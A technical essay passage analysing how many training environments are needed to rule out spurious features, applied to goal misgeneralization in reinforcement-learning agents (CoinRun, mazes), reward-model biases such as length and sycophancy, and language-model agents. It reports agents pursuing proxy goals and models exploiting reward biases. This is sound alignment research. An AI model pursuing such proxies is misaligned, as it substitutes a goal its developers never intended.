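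Two other experiments varied the number of environments without testing an invariance threshold. Wang, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on one, two, three and six environments, creating the set of six by mixing. The gap between training error and error in new environments shrank as they added environments, with two exceptions. In *Continuous Domain Generalization* (2025), the test error on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes fell below 10% with 20 environments and below 5% with more than 50. That method needs enough environments to learn how the correct model changes across them, so these numbers don't measure how many are needed to exclude spurious features.

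On real data, a model trained on hundreds of environments can still be much less accurate in new ones. Nguyen and colleagues trained their method to recognize 182 species in photographs from 243 wildlife cameras. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that here gives every species equal weight, was 51.1 on new photographs from the same cameras and 33.2 on photographs from cameras not used in training. The two other mixture-of-experts methods in the comparison scored 28.0 and 26.7 on photographs from the unseen cameras. The experiment used all 243 cameras throughout, so it doesn't show whether another hundred would have helped.

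## What do the counts say about proxy objectives in trained agents?

The counts suggest that a second family of tasks can be enough to rule out one known proxy objective, but ruling out many unknown ones may take far more. A proxy objective is a goal that differs from the intended one but matches it in training. The main experiments on agents each build in only one proxy, so they don't test how many families are needed to rule out several.

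The standard example comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained neural networks to play the platform game CoinRun using reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour to increase a reward. The agent was rewarded only for touching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. After 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, the agent reached the coin reliably. But when the coin was elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

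In this failure, called goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a different goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which a developer or user gives the system a flawed goal. The reward in CoinRun was correct, so the agent's failure there was not misspecification.

An agent's score can fail to show that it learned a proxy objective. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a script that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it was looking for coins.

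### Translating features into goals

To apply the counts to agents, we need a counterpart for each term in the theory.

| In the theory | Agent in CoinRun | Reward model | Imitation learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Reward | Which response people prefer | The expert's action |
| Invariant feature | Touching the coin | Accuracy, relevance | What the expert responds to |
| Spurious feature | Being at the end of the level | Length, flattery | Something that usually accompanies it |
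| Environment | All levels with one rule for placing the coin | Comparisons by one group of people | Demonstrations in one setting |

By this translation, the 100,000 training levels are a single environment, because one rule placed the coin in all of them. Reaching the end brings a reward of 10 in every level, so it passes any invariance test that compares these levels. In a second family of levels, where the coin can be anywhere, touching the coin still brings a reward of 10 but reaching the end usually brings nothing, so comparing the two families shows that reaching the end is a proxy.

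*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases like the original CoinRun levels, where two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. It proves that training in such an environment may result in goal misgeneralization.

Reported numbers of environments therefore need careful interpretation. According to *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), researchers use "environment scaling" for collecting more experience in a fixed benchmark, for adding tasks under fixed rules, and for building worlds with new rules. The theorems depend on whether the relation between the proxy and the reward changes, which can happen when a single coin is moved but can fail to happen across a thousand new worlds.

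### Where the translation fits and where it strains

The theorems apply most directly to reward models, because fitting one is an ordinary prediction problem on fixed data. A reward model learns from human comparisons to predict which of two responses people prefer, and developers then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) uses the same formal setup for reward models that judge images and text, training on one environment and testing on others. Such a test can reveal reliance on spurious features, but the IRM constraint would not exclude any features with only one training environment.

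Imitation learning is also a prediction problem, since the learner predicts what an expert would do. That description fits less well once the learner starts to act, because its mistakes can lead to situations the expert never demonstrated.

The counts are even harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because the theorems assume that the training distributions don't depend on the learner, while an agent's behaviour determines what data it gets. For example, an agent that always runs to the right seldom explores the rest of the level, so it has few chances to learn that a coin elsewhere is worth fetching.

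CoinRun also differs from the linear models in how much the spurious feature adds to prediction. The counts for linear models apply to spurious features that improve prediction even when the learner already uses all the invariant ones. Answer length may well do this in a reward model, since human judgements are noisy and some people like longer answers. In CoinRun, the coin completely determines the reward, so the spurious feature adds nothing once the agent uses the coin. A perfectly optimized agent would follow the coin without any invariance penalty as soon as any training levels placed it away from the end.

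Many goals can produce the same behaviour, as "go to the coin", "go to the end wall" and "move right" do in the original levels. Langosco and colleagues distinguished the last two by making the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. This behaviour fits "move right" better than "go to the end wall".

The theorems also concern predictors, which are only one part of such an agent. The CoinRun agent had a critic, which predicts future reward, and an actor, which chooses the moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there, yet the actor ran on past the wall, so the two had learned different proxies. As Langosco and colleagues point out, an actor might pursue a proxy even if the critic had learned to predict the true reward, so an invariance guarantee for the critic would not rule this out.

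Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization refers only to behaviour. The reward in the new environment must be low, and the agent's path $\tau$ must satisfy

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

on average. Here $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the path averaged over many possible goals, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is its probability averaged over policies that need not have any goal. In a simple grid, paths to the place where the goal used to be had a log-probability about 16 units higher under $p_{\text{agt}}$. For paths that wandered at random when the start position changed, it was 3 units lower. The definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal internally, and the experiments don't show that it does.

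### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues then varied the share of training levels with randomly placed coins. A share of 2% greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. With 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000. The proxy of moving right lost reward in only some of those, because an agent that moves right often collects a randomly placed coin by accident.

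This success is consistent with the linear counts. With one spurious dimension, the theory requires two or three environments, and the training mixture contains two families of levels. The experimenters also knew which correlation to break, and random placement breaks it thoroughly.

The counts are large when many features may be spurious and nobody knows which. Under the linear theory, 100 spurious dimensions would require 101 or 102 families, however many levels each family contains. A designer who could list all 100 features and randomize them independently might need only one extra family. Similarly, invariant causal prediction needs only two environments when the second changes every candidate variable.

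Partly breaking the correlation between a proxy and the reward can also stop agents from learning the proxy. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins somewhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept using location as a proxy until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

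When two features are perfectly correlated in training, the data cannot determine which one the agent will pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour influenced its choice more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in mazes to reach objects with a fixed colour and shape, then tested them on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than colour did.

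Brown and Young trained 298 agents, many of them on two goals in sequence. Features of the first goal often kept their value after the second stage, and when the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the final preferences considerably. The counting theorems don't account for order, since they treat the training environments as a set. This may not matter much, because a model without order information predicted the agents' choices almost as well as one with it. Each agent was trained only once, so some of the differences between individual agents may be due to chance.

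### How rare can the revealing levels be?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if some policy optimal for the proxy loses more than a given amount $C$ of the true reward there. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. The share of distinguishing levels is $\alpha$ in training and $\beta$ in deployment.

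Suppose the total reward in a level is always between 0 and 1, and training finds a policy whose average reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. Their first theorem shows that if $\alpha\le\epsilon$, this policy may pursue the proxy everywhere. Such a policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$ in training, but it can exceed $\beta C$ in deployment. With $\alpha=1\%$, $\epsilon=2\%$, $\beta=100\%$ and $C=0.5$, a policy that loses at most 0.01 in training can lose more than 0.5 in deployment. The theorem shows that such a policy is possible, but it doesn't show that training will find it.

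The proposed remedy is to train against the worst level instead of the average one. A policy's regret in a level is the best achievable reward minus the reward the policy gets. In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and training seeks the policy with the lowest maximum regret. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy has zero regret everywhere, so any policy within $\epsilon$ of the minimax optimum has regret of at most $\epsilon$ in every level. This gives the second theorem, which states that such a policy stays within $\epsilon$ of the best possible under any deployment distribution over those levels.

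The adversary has to maximize regret rather than minimize the agent's reward. Otherwise it could choose mazes where walls surround the cheese, so every policy gets zero reward and the agent learns nothing.

This guarantee covers every proxy that some available level would expose, including proxies nobody has thought of, and it is not stated in terms of the number of environments or the spurious dimension. But it requires an adversary that can find those levels and a reward that is correct in them. A correct reward is easy to provide in a game, but human feedback may be wrong in strange cases.

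In the experiments, a simulated mouse moved through small mazes with one built-in proxy at a time, and the share of levels that distinguished the proxy from the goal ranged from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed a share of about 10% when the proxy was the corner where the cheese usually lay, and also when the goal was to open chests and the proxy was to collect keys. It needed about 1% when the proxy was a dish on which the cheese usually lay.

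Even these small shares amount to many levels. With the paper's settings, ordinary training on the corner task draws roughly 1.6 million levels. At a share of 1%, the agent still learned to go to the corner, even though about 15,000 levels had the cheese elsewhere. Breaking one known correlation may take only one extra family of levels, but that family must also make up a large enough share of training.

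The regret-based methods were usually more robust. One stores high-regret levels and returns to them often. ACCEL, which is more advanced, also edits stored levels to make similar ones. On the corner task, both worked with 1% distinguishing levels. When ACCEL was given the exact best achievable reward for each level, it did well in all three tasks even with 0.001% distinguishing levels.

In practice, the best achievable reward has to be estimated from the agent's own past performance. On the keys-and-chests task, the agent rarely happened to do well on distinguishing levels, so the estimates were poor and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Some trained agents also failed when the cheese was in particular positions. A network can evidently behave well over most of the training range and still fail in isolated places, as the nonlinear theory allows.

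### Reward models and features that nobody targeted

A common remedy for language models is to penalize one known spurious feature, but the model may then exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model against a reward model, varying only the length penalty, and also measured features that the penalty did not target.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
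|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change, and its sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, did not change significantly.

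A small Gaussian model shows how this can happen. Suppose length and confidence each have variance 1 and a correlation of −0.5, because shorter responses hedge less. The reward model gives them weights $a$ and $b$, and $\beta$ now stands for the penalty for departing from the starting model. Training then shifts average length by $(a-b/2)/\beta$ and average confidence by $(b-a/2)/\beta$. If $a$, $b$ and $\beta$ are all 1, both averages rise by 0.5 from the starting model. If $a$ is 0 instead, average length falls by 0.5 and average confidence rises by 1. Anchor regression had a similar side effect.

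Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another, even if the test includes the true quality of every response. Their proof constructs cases where the test data are identical but the starting models differ, so training leads to different results. Detecting the replacement requires measuring other features in the trained model's own output. None of the 30 publications they surveyed reported enough to show that a bias had been removed and not replaced. Even a full report would cover only the features the researchers had listed.

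Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) give a count for reward models in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They assume that each response depends on hidden variables, and that a known label, such as "short" or "long", affects only the $n_S$ spurious variables. They state that two values of the label are enough to recover the other variables, whereas earlier work needed $2n_S+1$.

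The lower count requires every set of outcomes that depends on the spurious variables to have a different probability under each label. Two labels cannot meet this condition if the hidden variables are continuous, because one can always combine outcomes that are likelier under "short" with others that are likelier under "long" until the probabilities match. For example, if a spurious variable has variance 1 and its mean is 0 for short responses and 1 for long ones, its distance from 0.5 has the same distribution in both groups. A learner could mistake that distance for an unbiased feature.

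If nobody can name the spurious variable, Ng and colleagues treat human labelers as environments and keep the variables that affect every labeler's judgement. This fails if all the labelers share a bias, such as a preference for confident answers. The method also requires at least as many different patterns of judgement as there are hidden variables, so the count again grows with the dimension.

Their experiments varied how strongly an artificial cue predicted the preferred response. In one, the cue was the phrase "Yes, you are right." Their method's worst accuracy across the test conditions was 63%, compared with 47% for a standard reward model. The tests changed only the cue they had added to the training data. Similarly, the invariance analysis in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) covers length and sycophancy. The model's predicted reward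 hardly varied with length (the standard deviation across length groups was 0.03), but that result does not extend to other features.

Another approach specifies the intended qualities instead of the spurious features. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model lists qualities that should matter, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of those qualities. The reward model learns to prefer the better version, and to score two answers equally when they are paired with an unrelated question, because neither answers it.

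They also tested features that training had not targeted. Across 23 kinds of change that should not affect a ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant code, their best version beat the comparison models on 21. This is some of the better evidence that a reward model can resist spurious features that its training didn't list, though the test covers only changes that someone thought to include.

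In an accompanying theorem, the number of rewritten examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. With 10 intended qualities, going from 100 to 10,000 spurious attributes roughly doubles the number of examples. The theorem assumes that each rewrite changes exactly one intended quality and that spurious attributes do not depend on the intended ones. Real rewrites fit these assumptions less well, since making an answer more complete usually makes it longer.

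### More environments for language-model agents

Language-model agents now train on hundreds or thousands of environments. *RLVE* (2025) trained four language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments with automatically checkable answers, and tested them on 50 others. Performance on the new environments improved consistently as the number of training environments grew. The paper notes that even a single environment can generate unlimited data, so the gain came from the variety of environments rather than the amount of data.

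*Agent-World* (2026) trained agents to use software tools in up to 1,978 environments. The average score on four test domains rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5%, with smaller gains beyond 500 environments.

These scores measure capability, and a higher score can come from better skills, less reliance on proxies or both. An agent that pursues a shortcut will also score well if the test environments reward the same shortcut as the training ones. To measure reliance on proxies, the test environments would have to break a correlation that held throughout training, as moving the coin did.

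## Are the counts out of reach when a proxy can take many forms?

When a proxy can take many forms, the counts are out of reach for some methods but not for all. The argument that they are out of reach in general has three premises:

1. The features that could serve as a proxy vary in many independent directions.
2. Each training environment rules out at most one direction.
3. Developers have far fewer environments than there are directions.

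If all three are true, some proxy survives training. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe having more environments than spurious dimensions as "perhaps unlikely", and Chen and colleagues call a count that grows in proportion to $d_s$ "prohibitive for realistic applications". Neither group measured how many spurious dimensions real data have.

### How many directions can do harm

A direction can harm predictions only if it helps predict the target in training and its relation to the target can change later. The number of independent directions like this, the effective spurious dimension, may be much smaller than $d_s$. Suppose a set of images has 100 spurious features, but environments differ only through five causes, such as the camera and the season, each of which shifts the spurious means along a fixed direction. Six environments are then enough for IRM if the variances are equal and the differences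 between environments span all five directions. Any direction that passes IRM's test has the same mean in all six environments, and so in every other possible one.

Nobody seems to have measured this number directly, but studies of learned representations give some indication. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for spurious features in a classifier trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The layer they examined has 2,048 units, but the variance within a class falls off quickly after the first few directions. For each class, they took the 128 directions with the most variance and kept the ten that triggered the class most strongly. A person judged whether each of the ten represented the class or something else. They found 322 spurious features in 233 classes. One was a bird feeder, and several other classifiers also labelled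 photographs of a feeder with no bird as "hummingbird".

That is about 1.4 spurious features per affected class, so even the linear counts would be small for a single class. But the search could easily have missed some, because it covered only ten directions per class and counted only features that a person could recognise and that triggered the class without the object being present. A developer who wants to rid the whole classifier of spurious features also has to deal with hundreds of them.

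Reward models also seem to have several separate spurious directions. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, tested eight reward models on 13 kinds of flawed answer, such as answers that cite fake authorities or omit necessary caveats. For each model, they picked three or four kinds on which it did badly, estimated the direction in its internal features that separated flawed answers from good ones for each kind, and removed those directions from the final scoring step. The models then preferred the good answer 15 to 36 percentage points more often for the chosen kinds. For the other kinds, the change was between −2 and +4 points, so those probably depend mostly on other directions. This suggests an effective dimension above four but doesn't measure it, because the method assigns one direction to each kind of flaw by design.

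A more direct approach is to count directions by erasing them. This method fits a linear classifier to the features, erases the direction it uses, and repeats until no classifier does better than chance. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that the number of rounds depends on the choice of coordinates. In their example, $S$ and $N$ are independent standard normal variables, and the label is the sign of $S$. If the features are $S$ and $N$, one erasure removes all information about the label. If the features are instead $S+N$ and $N$, which carry the same information, the best linear classifier uses the direction $(1,-1)$, and erasing it leaves the sum of the features, $S+2N$. This sum still predicts the label correctly 65% of the time, so the method needs a second round, even though the label depends on only one variable.

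An invertible change of coordinates does not change the rank of the differences between the environments' class means. With finite data, though, someone has to decide which differences are large enough to count, and that decision depends on the scale of the features. While the rank is still rising with each new environment, it gives only a lower bound on the effective dimension. Even after it levels off, it describes only environments like the ones sampled.

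The effective dimension can also change during training. Lamparth and colleagues measure how much a reward model relies on each feature by finding the best linear approximation to the reward on a given set of responses. Optimizing a language model against the reward changes the responses, which changes the coefficients of that approximation, so a feature that hardly matters in the original data may matter a lot in the optimized output.

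### What one environment can rule out

Under IRM's constraint in the linear model, each environment rules out at most one direction because it contributes one equation. Methods that compare class means have the same limit, but those that compare covariances do not, and they can work with two environments. A single environment can also rule out many directions if it randomizes many features separately.

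Suppose three spurious cues, each +1 or −1, always match the label in the first environment. In the second environment, a separate coin toss sets each one. Among positive examples, the average of the cues changes from $(1,1,1)$ to $(0,0,0)$, which is a change in one direction. But their covariance matrix changes from zero to $\mathrm{diag}(1,1,1)$, which has rank three and so reveals all three directions. If one coin toss sets all three cues together, the average changes in the same way, but the covariance difference has rank one because the cues are equal in every example.

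Data that nobody designed will often look more like the single coin toss. A new hospital may change the scanner, the forms and the patients all at once. The premise that each environment rules out only one direction is false in general, but avoiding the limit requires either a designer who can vary the features separately or a covariance method that assumes the invariant features keep the same distribution within each class.

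### Thousands of generated environments

The premise that environments are scarce fits hospitals better than simulators. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games, including CoinRun, with program-generated levels. They trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. In almost all the games, agents overfitted badly to small training sets. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to do about as well on new levels as on the training levels.

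The new levels came from the same generator, so anything it kept constant in training was also constant in the test. An agent could close this gap completely and still pursue a proxy, as the CoinRun agent trained on 100,000 levels did. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, also tested agents on levels designed by people, and their results suggest that success on those levels depends heavily on the generator's design.

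Developers can now generate environments for language-model agents in large numbers too. In 2025, *RLVE* built 400 by hand, because language models had trouble writing unambiguous problems and reliable checks of the answers. By early 2026, *Agent World Model* had generated 1,000 automatically. Training an agent on 10 of these made it much worse, probably because it overfitted, but training on 100 improved it and 526 improved it further.

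The number of environments matters less than what differs between them. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how performance on held-out tasks improves with different kinds of variety. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the success rate. As the amount of variety $D$ grows, the loss falls towards a floor, with the gap shrinking as $D^{-\alpha}$.

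| What increases | Example | Exponent $\alpha$ | Reduction from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Another problem in the same code repository | 0.07 | 5% |
| Structures | A different test tool in the same repository | 0.28 | 18% |
| Worlds | A new repository | 0.44 | 26% |

If these fits held over a wide enough range, multiplying the number of seeds by a thousand would reduce the loss by about the same proportion as tripling the number of worlds. In one experiment with coding agents that kept the number of environments at 64, replacing 64 variants of one repository with eight variants of each of eight repositories raised the success rate in new repositories from 18.0% to 26.1%.

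In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) found much the same with 849 models trained on subsets of 458,752 tasks from 64 generated apps. As the budget grew, adding apps and databases became more useful than adding tasks. A formula based only on the number of tasks predicted the normalized scores of the largest training runs with an average error of 0.171. Including how the tasks were divided among apps and databases cut the error to 0.029. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), likewise concludes that the gains from adding environments soon level off unless the environments are diverse.

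These experiments measure success on new tasks rather than reliance on proxies. Still, their main finding is what we would expect from the linear theory, since repeating the same kind of variation does not test any new direction.

### The limit set by the generator

In the linear model, this limit is exact. Suppose a program generates 100,000 levels by varying 20 parameters, and the spurious means depend linearly on those parameters:

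$$\mu_e=\mu_0+M\theta_e.$$

The vector $\theta_e$ contains the 20 parameters of level $e$, and $M$ is a fixed matrix with 20 columns. The means of two levels differ by $M(\theta_e-\theta_{e'})$, a combination of those columns, so all 100,000 levels together shift the means in at most 20 directions. If $d_s=200$, at least 180 directions remain untested. Twenty-one well-chosen levels would cover the same 20 directions. The other 99,979 would not increase the rank, though they may well help the agent learn the game.

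The untested directions are dangerous if the constant part of the means, $\mu_0$, has a component in them. Suppose this component has length 2, all variances are 1, and there is one invariant feature with mean 1. IRM then uses the spurious feature along this component. As in the earlier example with the same means, it is right 98.7% of the time in each of the 100,000 levels but 9% of the time if the component reverses. The coin's fixed place at the end of each CoinRun level was such a constant.

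Comparing covariances does not remove the limit. If the levels differ only through the 20 parameters, the covariance difference between any two groups of levels has rank at most 20.

A nonlinear generator can vary the means in more directions than it has parameters. For example, if one parameter $\theta$ shifts one feature by $\theta$ and another by $\theta^2$, levels with $\theta=0$, 1 and 2 have means $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,4)$, which vary in two directions. But the means from a smooth generator with 20 parameters still lie on a surface of at most 20 dimensions, and a nonlinear model can behave differently away from that surface.

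### Choosing environments deliberately

A designer can make each new environment more useful by choosing it to break whatever correlation has survived so far. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a third environment with mean $(1,1)$ excluded the surviving direction $p=(1,2)/\sqrt5$, but only narrowly, because it raised the smallest eigenvalue of Zhou and colleagues' coverage matrix to 0.39. A mean of the same length in the opposite direction to $p$, at about $(-0.63,-1.26)$, raises the eigenvalue to 6.2, which makes $p$ much easier to detect with finite data.

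In the linear model, the designer can calculate $p$ from the training data without knowing in advance what it represents. Producing an environment that reverses $p$ may be harder. If none of the generator's parameters affects $p$, no choice of levels will reverse it, and the designer has to add a parameter. Minimax regret training has the same limit, because its adversary can choose only levels that the generator can make.

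New kinds of variation are expensive. He et al. used a generator that could make only 384 distinct structures, so 116 of their planned 500 environments reused a structure in a different world. They put the cost of a synthetic environment at about \$4.10 and that of a new task at \$0.18. They estimate that new worlds give the most improvement per dollar as long as each costs less than about \$40, but a code repository with working tests may well cost more.

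Another survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), describes less demanding ways to avoid redundancy, such as filtering out near-duplicates and covering different tools and domains. But similarity between environments is a poor guide to whether a proxy's relation to the reward has changed. For example, two CoinRun levels can look quite different even though both have the coin at the end.

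### What an audit could count

An audit of training data could count the independent directions in which the environments vary, instead of the environments themselves. A rough upper limit on this number is easy to calculate. If a property is fixed within each of $n$ groups of environments, its mean can vary in at most $n-1$ directions, however many environments each group contains.

| Training set | Number of items | Groups | Most directions varied between groups |
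|---|---|---|---|
| Szot and colleagues | 458,752 tasks | 64 apps | 63 |
| He and colleagues, coding | 128 environments | 11 repositories | 10 |
| CoinRun, original levels | 100,000 levels | 1 rule for placing the coin | 0 |

A closer audit would estimate the class means in each environment, express their differences in within-class standard deviations, and report the number of directions in which those differences exceed sampling noise. It should also list the features that predict the reward but never vary independently of it, since the learner could still use one of them as a proxy. In CoinRun, that list would include being at the end of the level.

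For reward models, Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing against the corrected reward from at least two starting models. The audit would then report accuracy and how length, confidence and sycophancy change. They prove that tracking several features in the optimized output can distinguish a successful correction from one that replaces the bias or goes too far.

Even a complete count of linear directions would not rule out the ball construction in a nonlinear model.

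### Infeasible for one method, for linear models, or without assumptions

The claim that IRM needs an infeasible number of environments combines the linear threshold theorem with a guess that real problems have more effective spurious dimensions than developers have environments. Even if the guess is right, another method may succeed on the same data.

Whether the count is infeasible for linear models in general depends on what changes between environments. If only the spurious means change, and they are linearly independent, no method can succeed with $d_s$ environments or fewer. In the two-environment example, the spurious feature $s=p^\top z_e$ has mean 0.894 in both environments, the invariant feature has mean 1 in both, and each has variance 1. Nothing in the training data shows which of the two will change later. If their roles were swapped, the data would be the same, so any method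 would return the same predictor, which could not be the optimal invariant predictor in both cases. But if the spurious variances also change, ISR-Cov may need only two environments, even with hundreds of spurious dimensions.

Excluding proxies is impossible without assumptions, but this has little to do with how many forms a proxy can take. If nothing links the training environments to later ones, any feature that has been stable so far may change in the next environment. Kamath and colleagues showed this using a path of environments, with only two features and infinitely many training environments. Every method that learns from past data has the same problem, so the useful question is which assumption to make.
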